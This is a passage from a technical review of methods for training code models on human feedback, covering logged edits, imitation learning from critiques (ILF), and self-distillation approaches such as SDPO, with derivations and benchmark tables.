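The recorded data still affects the grade more when it contains no edit. The grader then fails any response that proposes one, so if the developer overlooked a bug, the model could learn not to suggest a fix. When the recorded data contains an edit, the grader can accept a response that proposes none if it judges that reasonable.

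Human behaviour also shaped the grader's instructions. An AI agent revised them over 24 rounds to make the grader agree better with signals such as acceptance and dismissal. False negatives fell by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that part of the final model's improvement could come from the grader's own abilities. They also used the same examples for one of their evaluations, so that evaluation is not fully independent.

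For another benchmark, people labelled reference suggestions as bad (0), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). A suggestion that matches a reference gets that reference's score, and a language model scores the others. Ten acceptable suggestions therefore score the same as one good one. A log of acceptances doesn't record this difference between acceptable and good suggestions.

The final test is a randomised experiment with Copilot users. One measure, accepted and retained characters, counts the characters a user accepts and hasn't reverted 30 seconds or five minutes later. This filters out suggestions that people accept and immediately undo, but it still fully counts code with bugs the user hasn't noticed. Longer suggestions can also raise the total without being better. Developers in Liang and colleagues' data abandoned many completions within 15 minutes, so the five-minute check may miss some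 rejections.

Dismissals also depend on more than the quality of the code. An interface change that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form cut dismissals by 22.4% with the same model. A team that treated each dismissal as a judgement of the code would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

### Offline scores and what users did

Gong and colleagues compared offline scores with user behaviour for 20 candidate models in two phases of development. Each phase had at most ten experiments, and none of the correlations they report was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

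The most consistent result came from a benchmark in which a language model judges new suggestions, given a record of whether a user accepted or rejected an earlier one. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer real dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45 in the two phases. These estimates are very uncertain, and the second correlation could plausibly be zero.

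Higher scores on the human-labelled benchmark correlated with more dismissals (0.84 and 0.60). They also correlated with more suggestions shown, so a model may score higher partly because it makes suggestions more often. Scores on a version of HumanEval adapted to completion correlated only weakly with retained characters (0.07 to 0.36), so a gain in pass@1 may not change how much users keep.

### What to check before counting an edit

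Where tests for the original task exist, a team should run them on both the original and the edited program. If only the edited program passes, the edit fixed a bug. If both pass, the edit may reflect taste or a new requirement. If only the original passes, the developer has either changed the goal or broken the program, and the pair shouldn't be used for training. This check would catch the change from `[:3]` to `[:5]`.

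Without tests, someone has to read the edit alongside the model's input for the original code. They should check that a person made the change, that it serves the same task, and that the input contained the information needed to get the code right. Several saved versions of one completion should count as one correction. Unedited code should count as approved only if there is some sign that someone checked it, such as a test run.

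A team that needs only a few hundred corrections can feasibly read every candidate. If 22% of candidates survive, as in Google's data, 100 corrections require about 460 candidates. Reading those would take about 15 hours at two minutes each, which is a guess. Writing 100 critiques with fixes would take 45 hours, at the 27 minutes that Angelica Chen and colleagues report. However, the 15 hours exclude building the filters, and few teams have enough logs to find 460 good candidates.

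A team can also ask for repairs directly. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave nine programmers faulty Codex completions with unit tests and asked them to make the code do its task properly. Six people worked on each task, so the researchers could calculate what fraction changed each token. A token that five out of six people change is probably part of a fault, whereas a single logged edit could be one person's preference. But each session took about an hour and cost $50, while edits logged during ordinary work require no extra time or payment.

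## Training on refinements written from human critiques

Programmers can also correct a model by describing a fault in its code without repairing it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can't use such a critique directly, because it needs a target program. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) gets the target from a refiner, which rewrites the faulty program to follow the critique. Angelica Chen and colleagues first tested the method on code in 2023. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues derived the method more generally and tried other refiners.

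### One round of ILF

A round has five steps:

1. The code model writes several programs for each task, and the developer keeps those that fail the unit tests.
2. A person writes a critique of one failing program per task.
3. The refiner reads the task, the failing program and the critique, and writes a number of refinements.
4. The developer runs the tests on the refinements and discards any that fail.
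5. SFT trains the code model on the rest, with the task as the prompt and the refinement as the target.

The last step trains the code model to write the corrected program from the task alone, without the critique or the failing program. The model therefore does not need critiques when people use it.

In the `sum_three_smallest_nums` example, the person writes in the critique that the program should disregard negatives and 0. The refiner might add the correct filter, `x > 0`, use `x >= 0` instead, or copy the old program unchanged. Only the tests distinguish these outcomes. The unchanged program fails again, but if no test list contains a zero, the `x >= 0` version passes and can become a training target, even though the person explicitly mentioned zero.

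A developer can repeat the round with the improved model, but each repeat needs new critiques because the model's mistakes will have changed. Chen and colleagues ran a single round on code.

### Why the method reduces to SFT

Write $x_0$ for the failing program, $f$ for the critique and $x_1$ for a refinement. The reward $R(x_1, t)$ is 1 if $x_1$ passes all the tests for task $t$ and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues define an ideal distribution over programs,

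$$\pi^*_t(x_1) \propto \exp\big(\alpha R(x_1, t)\big),$$

in which a passing program is $e^\alpha$ times as likely as a failing one. The aim is to bring the code model close to it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. The only part of it that depends on $\theta$ is

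$$-\mathbb{E}_t \sum_{x_1} \pi^*_t(x_1) \log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid t),$$

which is the SFT loss averaged over programs from the ideal distribution.

Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, since that would mean already having correct programs for tasks the model can't solve. Chen and colleagues instead sample from a proposal distribution $q_t$ and correct for the difference with weights. The proposal is

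$$q_t(x_1) \propto \sum_{x_0, f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid t)\; \mathbf{1}[x_0 \text{ fails}]\; p(f \mid t, x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)\; \mathbf{1}[x_1 \text{ passes}],$$

where $p$ describes the critiques people write and $\pi_\psi$ is the refiner. From left to right, the factors are the first four steps of the round.

The exact weight of a refinement is $\pi^*_t(x_1) / q_t(x_1)$. The researchers can't compute $q_t$, so they assume that it is about the same for every sampled refinement, on the grounds that human critiques are of high quality. As $\alpha$ grows, only the best refinement $x_1^*$ for each task keeps any weight, and the loss becomes

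$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid t)\big].$$

This is ordinary SFT. With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing refinements tie for best, so the researchers chose one per task at random.

The assumption about $q_t$ changes what the code model learns. Suppose (with invented figures) that the refiner writes the filter line in 20% of its refinements and a clumsy but correct loop in 1%. The ideal distribution gives both programs the same probability, so the exact weights would count each loop 20 times as heavily as each filter line. Without the weights, the code model imitates $q_t$, the distribution of programs that the people, the refiner and the tests produce together.

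That is probably an improvement. A distribution that gives every passing program equal probability would put nearly all of it on programs padded with pointless code, because there are far more of those. But it also means the derivation gives no guarantee beyond the quality of the refinements. ILF trains a model to imitate corrected programs, as SFT on edits does, except that a refiner does the editing.

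### The experiment with CodeGen-Mono

The code experiment used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model from 2022. It is far weaker than current code models, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues had it write 30 programs for each of the 974 tasks in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. All 30 programs failed on 321 of the tasks.

For these tasks, annotators picked a failing program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique and then repaired the program themselves. The researchers checked this work and kept 195 sets of failing program, critique and repair. They used 44 of these to train the refiner, which was another copy of CodeGen-Mono. The refiner then made 30 attempts to apply the critique on each of 128 further tasks. At least one attempt passed the tests on 78 of these tasks, and the researchers trained the final model on one passing refinement from each.

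The model received very little training. The researchers considered batches of 32 to 128 programs and at most five passes over the data, so the model's weights changed at most 15 times.

For comparison, they trained more copies of CodeGen-Mono on other correct programs for the same tasks. One copy trained on the annotators' repairs and one on the reference solutions that come with MBPP. For two more, InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, wrote both the critiques and the refinements. The scores below are for 100 separate test tasks.

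| Training programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT critiques and refinements, one example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT critiques and refinements, two examples in its prompt | 25% | 59% |

The abstract of the 2024 paper reports ILF's gain as an increase from 22% to 36%, but the 22% is the score of the model trained on reference solutions. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, the gain is 10 points, which is still large for 78 short programs.

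### Whether critiques beat edits

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from critiques is more effective and needs fewer samples than training only on demonstrations, which include both reference solutions and human repairs. For human repairs, this conclusion depends on the difference between 36% with critiques and 33% with repairs.

A three-point gap on only 100 test tasks is weak evidence, even though all the models were tested on the same tasks. If two models' per-task results had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference could still be about 3 points, as large as the gap. There is no gap at pass@10. The table also has only one score per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

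The ILF model also benefited from edits, because its refiner learned from 44 human repairs how to apply critiques. The comparison is therefore between edits alone and edits combined with critiques.

The two methods didn't use the same amount of human work either. Besides the 122 critiques that Chen and colleagues count, ILF used another 50 on tasks where the refiner never succeeded. Those 50 tasks also had human repairs, all of which had passed the tests. The researchers left these repairs out of the repair model's training set to keep the tasks the same for every method. A team that had paid for edits would have trained on all of them. With 128 repairs instead of 78, the model might have matched or overtaken ILF.

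An annotator's critique stayed in the dataset only if the same person's repair passed the tests and made a small enough change. Without repairs to filter them this way, more of the critiques would probably be wrong or describe faults that are hard to fix.

The researchers searched for the best learning rate, batch size and number of training passes for every other method, but for ILF they reused the settings they had found for the reference solutions, because they had already used the validation tasks to train the refiner. ILF might have scored a little higher with its own search.

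The experiment shows that critiques can work about as well as edits on short Python functions if a few dozen edits are available to train the refiner. It can't show how well either works relative to pairwise comparisons, because none of the code models were trained on those.

### How much the refiner can use

The code model can learn from a critique only as far as the refiner, the model that revises the code, can apply it. Before any fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues gave CodeGen-Mono one worked example in its prompt and asked it to apply the human critiques. Its refinements had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 13.8%.

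A refinement can pass even if the model ignores the critique, so the researchers shuffled the critiques to pair each program with a critique of a different one. Pass@1 fell to 0.4% and pass@10 to 4.0%. The untrained model was evidently using the critiques, but rarely well enough to write a passing refinement.

Training on 44 repairs paired with critiques raised the refiner's pass@1 to 19% and its pass@10 to 47%. This is the largest improvement from a few dozen corrections in the experiment. The researchers report the shuffling test only for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training made the refiner better at following critiques, better at repairing programs in general, or both.

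They also compare these scores with 0% for the original model, which exaggerates the improvement. They chose tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts, so its score on those attempts had to be zero. The model would probably have solved a few of the tasks in 30 new attempts.

The tests also contribute information, separately from the critique. If 19% of refinements pass, learning that a particular one passed provides $-\log_2 0.19 \approx 2.4$ bits. Without this filter, about four in five of the refinements used for training would have been broken programs, and training on them would probably have done harm.

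The 50 critiques that led to no passing refinement had no effect on the final model. They probably addressed harder faults than the other 78, so the refiner also skews the training set towards faults that are easy to repair. Human repairs don't have this limitation, because each one supplies a working program however hard the fault was.

Chen and colleagues found that the refiner's pass rate fell steadily as critiques addressed more bugs. A critique that covers more bugs gives the refiner more information, but the refiner has to apply all of it correctly for the program to pass. The researchers suggest splitting a critique into steps and applying them one at a time, an approach that earlier work had found to work well for CodeGen models. The pass rate may also have fallen simply because programs with more bugs are harder to repair, with or without a critique.

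### Code close to what the model already writes

The reference solutions are correct programs for the same tasks, yet pass@1 fell from 26% to 22% after training on them, while repairs and refinements raised it. Chen and colleagues suspected that they were too unlike the model's own code, and measured this with perplexity. For a program of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid t, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

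This is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, so it is low for code that the model would readily write.

Before fine-tuning, CodeGen-Mono gave the three sets of programs broadly similar perplexities, but more of the reference solutions had values of 100 or above. At a perplexity of 100, a typical token has a probability of 0.01, or 6.6 bits of surprise, so a 30-token program would carry about 200 bits, compared with 9.4 bits for the whole line that fixes the three-lowest-numbers function. A few of these high-perplexity programs could supply much of the gradient in a set of 78, and much of that would push the model towards another programmer's layout and variable names.

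Repairs and refinements start from a program that the model wrote. The annotators picked programs that needed little work and changed as little as possible, and the refiner learned from their example, so most tokens in the result come from the model's original program. This similarity to the original results from the annotators' instructions and is as strong in edits as in refinements. It would probably be weaker in corrections from people who rewrite freely, like the editors in Wang and colleagues' data.

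The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They could have done so by training one model on the low-perplexity reference solutions and another on the rest. Austin and colleagues improved their models by training on more of MBPP's own problems for more steps, so distance from the model's own code may also matter less with more training.

Even so, the 11-point gap between human repairs and reference solutions is harder to attribute to chance than the 3-point gap between refinements and repairs. The experiment's evidence for correcting the model's own programs instead of supplying new solutions is therefore stronger than its evidence for preferring critiques to edits.

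### Critiques written by models

Training on InstructGPT's critiques and refinements gave a pass@1 of 19% or 25%, no better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues also tried using more InstructGPT critiques and refinements, covering 50, 100 and 200 tasks. Scores rose modestly but stayed below the ILF model's.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 critiques from each source. The human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. Of the InstructGPT critiques, 14% identified nothing to correct, although every program had failed its tests, and another 8% were unrelated to the fault. None of the human critiques had either problem.

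One published example is a function for the angle of a complex number, which calls `complex(a,b)` when `b` is already an imaginary number. The human critic correctly wrote that the comma should be a plus sign, which is very close to an edit. InstructGPT's critique recommended `atan2`, which doesn't accept complex numbers. InstructGPT wrote only "Great job!" about another program, which counted capital letters instead of letters whose position matched their place in the alphabet.

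However, the human annotators saw all the unit tests and which ones had failed, while InstructGPT's prompt contained only the task, one worked case and the program. This could explain part of the difference, particularly for output format errors, which 36% of human critiques addressed, compared with 14% of InstructGPT's. A person who sees that a test expects a tuple can easily notice that the function returns a set.

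Annotators who see the tests can also write critiques that describe a quirk of the test instead of a fault in the program. In one task, the function should count the lists inside a tuple. The annotator wrote that the code works for tuples of several lists but needs a special case when the input is a single list. Python doesn't treat a list in parentheses as a tuple, so this special case contradicts the written task. A refinement that followed the critique would pass the tests, and a model trained on it would learn the quirk.

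The comparison also changed two things at once, since InstructGPT replaced both the human critics and the trained refiner. The researchers noticed that InstructGPT's refinements were often correct even when its critiques were not, so bad critiques can't be the only reason for the low scores. To isolate the effect of the critiques, they would have had to give the human critiques and InstructGPT's to the same refiner.

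Model critics have improved much since then. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human supervision by rewarding critiques that led a fixed code model to correct its programs. The critic raised pass rates for that model and for stronger ones. Repeated rounds of critique and revision improved scores on difficult benchmarks by up to 106.1%, though this is a relative gain, which can look large when the starting score is low. These gains came at inference time, with no change to the code model's weights. But a developer with good tests could also use such a critic in the second step of ILF, without people writing any critiques.

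### A contrary report about chat feedback

Chen and colleagues mention one result that seems to go against theirs. According to them, Bai, Jones and colleagues found that training on natural language feedback improved code no more than prompting did (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

In the original experiment, crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. Workers could complain in their next message, which would influence the following responses, but only the choices trained the reward model. The workers had no instructions to test the assistant's coding, and Bai and colleagues say their data contains no significant amount of code.

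The researchers then used reinforcement learning to further train models they had already fine-tuned on Python, with reward models based on about 140,000 of these comparisons. Small models did worse on HumanEval afterwards. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, improved modestly at every $k$ they tried, from 1 to 100. Prompting the original model with a few example conversations, including some about code, worked slightly better than the training. In the prompt's introduction to the task, the assistant claims to have tested the function itself.

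The experiment didn't include any critiques of code, so it isn't evidence against training on them. It is closer to a result about pairwise comparisons, and shows that a very large number of comparisons from general chat can do little to improve the code a model writes.

The prompting result points to a gap in the ILF experiment. Before fine-tuning, CodeGen-Mono scored 26% with no solved examples in its prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report its score with, for example, three of the repaired programs placed before each task. If that had also raised pass@1 to 33%, a team with few corrections could have skipped fine-tuning.

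### What stronger refiners change

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues gave the human critiques to two stronger refiners, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model had two worked examples in its prompt but no special training for the task. They then fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on the resulting refinements as before.

| Source of the training programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono refiner, trained on 44 repairs | 36% | 68% |
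| GPT-3.5 refiner | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4 refiner | 32% | 65% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |

The differences among the four results are within noise. With a strong refiner, the team no longer needs 44 edits, which removes the main objection to calling ILF a critique-based method. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results therefore compare critiques with edits more cleanly than the headline result does, and they show no difference between the two.

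GPT-4 was no better than a refiner with 6.1 billion parameters. This may be because GPT-4 writes in its own style, so its refinements could be further from CodeGen-Mono's code. Another possible reason is that the tests had already removed the weaker refiner's failures, so both sets contained only passing programs. The gaps are too small to show which explanation is right, or whether either is needed.

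Smaller models have also become better at applying critiques. In *RefineCoder* (2025), code models with 7 billion parameters repaired their own failed programs using either written suggestions or the results of running the code. Both helped on every benchmark, but the suggestions helped more. With them, the small models beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. The researchers call the suggestions human feedback, but GPT-4o wrote them after reading the problem, the failed code and the execution results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o's understanding of the problem. The experiment measured repair only while the suggestions were available, so it doesn't show what a model would retain after training on the repaired programs.

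The same doubt applies to human critiques when a strong model writes the refinements. GPT-4 can solve many MBPP tasks without help, and the appendix has no comparison in which GPT-4 repaired the programs without critiques. If it would have written the same refinements anyway, the critiques added nothing and CodeGen-Mono was learning only from GPT-4.

Before paying for many critiques, a developer can run the refiner on the failing programs without any to see how many it repairs alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that it repairs 80 out of 100 programs alone and 95 with critiques. Then only about 15 of the critiques yielded a training program that the refiner wouldn't have produced without them. The developer should have asked people to critique only the 20 programs that the refiner couldn't repair alone, and used the rest of their time for other tasks.

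This count leaves out critiques about qualities that tests don't measure, such as clarity or house style. A strong refiner can't infer a team's preferences as easily as it can find a bug, so these critiques should stay useful longer. But developers can't use tests to choose which of the resulting refinements to keep. In their work on summaries, which also have no tests, Chen and colleagues had a language model pick the refinement that best followed the critique. Human judges preferred its pick to a random refinement only 56% of the time.

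## Training the model to predict as if it had read the critique

ILF turns each critique into a corrected program before training the code model. Self-distillation skips that step and trains the model to make the same predictions without the critique as it makes with the critique in its prompt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) tested this on code in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, using large amounts of automatic feedback.

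### What a critique changes at each token

Suppose the model has written the faulty `sum_three_smallest_nums` and a person replies that the function needs to ignore negatives and 0. The training software puts this critique in the prompt and runs the model over the program it wrote, without generating anything new. This gives a second set of next-token probabilities at every position. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

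| Preceding text | Next token | Without critique | With critique | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lst` | `.sort` (written) | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `lst` | `=` | 0.02 | 0.60 | +3.40 |
| `lst.sort` | `()` (written) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| `return sum(` | `lst` (written) | 0.85 | 0.25 | −1.22 |
| `return sum(` | `[` | 0.03 | 0.50 | +2.81 |
| `lst[:` | `3` (written) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The critique makes `.sort` less likely because the program could filter the list first. The program sorts anyway, but it could still filter in the return line, with `sum([x for x in lst if x > 0][:3])`. So the critique changes the model's predictions at two places in the program and barely changes them elsewhere, although the person didn't mark any lines.

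Reinforcement learning from test results is much coarser. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, much as GitHub Copilot's training does. Every token of a failed attempt therefore gets the same negative weight, including the correct `3`. If all the attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

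The critique still carries only about 4.3 bits, and the extra detail in self-distillation comes from the model's knowledge of Python.

Hübotter and colleagues show a similar case with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and it used `range(1, n + 1)`. When the prompt included the feedback "Don't include n.", the model's probabilities changed mainly at the part of the code that sets the end of the range.

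### The objective and the algorithm

Write $t$ for the task, $y$ for the model's attempt and $f$ for the feedback. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), Hübotter and colleagues' method, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\Big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t, y_{<i}) \,\Big\|\, \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t, f, y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

The operator sg (stop-gradient) treats the predictions made with feedback as constants. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the model ignore the feedback. The gradient has the same form as in GRPO, except that each candidate token has its own weight, the log ratio in the table.

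Training repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each task, eight in the coding experiments.
2. The software runs the attempts and records the feedback on each one.
3. It computes the next-token probabilities along each attempt, with and without the feedback.
4. It updates the weights to bring the predictions without feedback closer to those with it.

The first update can be small where the fix begins. If we could adjust the token scores after `lst` directly, and all tokens other than `=` and `.sort` had a combined probability of 0.08 before the critique and 0.10 after it, a step of size 1 would raise the score for `=` by 0.09 and lower the score for `.sort` by 0.18. SFT on the edited program would raise the score for `=` by 0.98. The critique produces a smaller update because this form of the KL divergence weights each token by the probability the model already gives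 it. One critique may therefore change the model less than one edit at the same learning rate, though the update grows as `=` becomes more likely.

The target also changes during training, because the model being trained produces it. When Hübotter and colleagues took the target from the current model, training eventually diverged, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 49.3% when they used a slowly updated copy of the model instead, and 48.8% when they used a copy frozen at the start of training.

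### Results on competitive programming

The coding experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6 that were published between February and May 2025. The feedback imitated what a programming-contest site reports, such as the type of error and the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had passed, the prompt with feedback also included the passing program. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B after 80 training steps.

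| Training | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Average on four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 43.5 |
| SFT on passing programs written with feedback | 42.7% | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. SFT here is essentially ILF with the model as its own refiner, and it scored 6 points below SDPO even though it generated twice as many programs per step. On this benchmark, correcting the model's own attempts token by token worked better than imitating corrected programs.

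These gains may not carry over to new tasks. Hübotter and colleagues describe splitting each problem's tests between training and evaluation, but they don't describe splitting the problems, so the model was probably trained on the same problems used to measure its progress. On the harder prompts of ArenaHard-v2, which cover maths and coding, its score fell from 14.0 to 12.3. The team did hold out questions in experiments on science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, but the feedback there was another attempt that had passed, not text about the error.

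Training also involves far more attempts than people could critique individually. The reported settings imply 256 attempts per step and about 20,500 in total. At the starting accuracy, around 185 of the first 256 would fail, so if each failed attempt needed its own critique, 200 human critiques would last for one step. A critique that states a requirement, such as disregarding negatives, could be reused for every attempt at the same task.

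A separate test shows how much of the gain came from the error text. The researchers varied what they added to the prompt and trained for 60 steps.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy with the addition, before training | Accuracy without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error text | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A passing attempt, if there was one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

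With error text alone, the model ended up no better than it did after 80 steps of GRPO. A human critique without a passing program is most like this case, although a critique that explains the fix could help more than an error message.

Adding the failed attempt hurt performance because the model tended to repeat it. But leaving it out makes human critiques that refer to details of the failed program harder to use. A model can apply "disregard negatives and 0" without seeing the program, but it can hardly use advice to replace a comma with a plus sign.

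SDPO's advantage over GRPO was large for Qwen3-8B but small for the smallest Qwen3 models. With the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. For Qwen3-0.6B, Hübotter and colleagues got better results from a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO's signal. The same mixture slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's score.

Averaging the log ratios into one number per attempt worked worse than giving each token its own ratio, but it still beat GRPO. The text therefore helped even without detailed credit for each token.

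### Training on the second attempt, or on the critique itself

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques in two other ways. Their self-distillation method has the model write a second attempt $y_1$ after reading the critique, then trains it to write $y_1$ from the task alone. Each update follows

$$\big(R(y_1) - b_0\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid t),$$

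where $R$ is the reward and $b_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts pass, a correct revision gets a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one −0.25.

This form is meant to avoid several problems. The usual baseline would be the average reward of the second attempts, but then the learning signal fades when critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts succeed, 66% of groups of eight contain no failure. Every weight in those groups is zero, so the model learns nothing from them even if its first attempts are still poor.

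A second problem is that the revisions come from a model that has read the critique, while the update applies to the model that hasn't. An exact correction multiplies the update by the probability of $y_1$ without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. For a 50-token program, the ratio is about 0.005 if each token is 10% less likely without the critique, and about 117 if each is 10% more likely. Song and colleagues found that omitting the correction worked better, despite the resulting bias.

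Keeping only successful revisions, as ILF does, avoids both problems but ignores what the failures could teach. It also scored lower in their tests.

The model may also learn to mention the revision in its answers. Song and colleagues therefore told it to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique. In code, a comment such as "now ignores negatives" would be out of place in a first attempt.

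Their second method trains the model to predict the critique from the task and its first attempt, by adding the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(f \mid t, y_0)$$

to ordinary reinforcement learning. For the example function, the target would be the sentence about negatives and 0. The model doesn't have to apply the critique successfully, so this could get some use from critiques like the 50 in the ILF experiment that never led to a passing refinement. The benefit to the code is indirect, however. Song and colleagues' theoretical argument is that reward alone gives little signal when success is rare. At a 1% pass rate, estimating even one direction of the gradient takes on the order of 100 attempts, whereas every failed attempt can have a critique.

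For agent tasks, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also recommends adding feedback prediction, after finding only modest gains from self-distillation alone.

None of Song and colleagues' tasks involved code. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using critiques written by Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times larger. The scores below are for first attempts without a critique. The puzzle and maths scores are the fraction of correct answers, and a language model rated the stories from 1 to 10.

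| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with critiques in the conversation | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest path through a grid | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Maths (MATH500, trained on DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

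Simply adding critiques to the conversation didn't improve first attempts on these tasks. The two new methods more than doubled GRPO's scores on the puzzles, but on maths they gained only 2 to 4 points. Song and colleagues attribute the larger gains to training tasks that closely resembled the test tasks. The maths result is probably the better guide to how much training on critiques of one set of programs would help a model write different ones.

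The larger model's critiques could also contain the solution. In one grid puzzle, the critique listed every cell on the correct path, so the smaller model could revise its answer by copying the path. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect reduced the gains, but this doesn't show whether the reduction came from losing the explanations or the solutions.

### Replies from real users

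Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied SDPO to human-written text by treating each user's next message as feedback on the previous response. They took about 50,000 replies from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. An earlier project had selected these 14,000 conversations for signs of feedback, such as requests for corrections.

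Training improved scores for following instructions, but its effect on maths and coding was small and inconsistent. On the harder ArenaHard-v2 prompts, Qwen3-8B rose from 14.0 to 15.5 and Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead of the selected ones lowered its score to 13.4.

The older OpenAI models had written the responses, so the replies weren't about the trained model's own mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used a simpler update that adjusts only the tokens in the recorded response. In the example, it would lower the probability of `.sort` and spread the difference over all the alternatives, without specifically favouring `=`.

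Their results with few examples look much better. In a summarisation task, Qwen3-4B learned to write for a user who preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies, and more than 95% after 200. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries.

These results probably apply more to learning a house style than to fixing bugs. The simulated user had the same preferences every time, so all 50 replies repeated one message, whereas 50 critiques of faulty programs could each describe a different fault. Putting the user's preferences in the prompt also worked about as well as training, so a team with a single style rule may not need to fine-tune.

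Replies, like Google's logged edits, can contain information missing from the task, so training on one user's replies could teach the model to assume that everyone shares that user's preferences. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) instead keeps a description of the user's preferences and includes it in both the prompt with the reply and the prompt without it.

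### When the critique doesn't help or is wrong

If a model's predictions are the same with and without the critique, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) used LiveCodeBench v6 to measure this dependence. Before training, they compared a model's accuracy with and without extra text in the prompt. They tried six kinds of prompt, including error feedback, general advice and a control with nothing added, then trained for 50 steps with each.

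For Qwen3-8B, the final gain was about 1.5 times the initial gap, and the fitted line predicted almost no gain when there was no gap. The gain can exceed the gap because the predictions with feedback also improve during training. The line's slope was similar across four Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It was only 0.66 for Olmo-3-7B, where the reported statistics imply just three kinds of prompt.

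Before fine-tuning, a developer can therefore do a quick check by running the model on the critiqued tasks with and without the critiques and looking for a clear difference in pass@1. But a large difference doesn't guarantee transfer to new tasks, because a critique that spells out the fix would raise pass@1 on its own task even if it contained nothing useful for any other program.

Feedback can help in training even when it doesn't lead straight to a correct program. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately on 19 very difficult problems. The model never solved 15 of them with one round of feedback in its prompt, but repeated SDPO updates still helped. On the nine hardest, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling. The feedback must have shifted some probabilities in a useful direction, but each round needed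 new attempts and new feedback, and the average number of attempts before the first solution fell by only about 20%.

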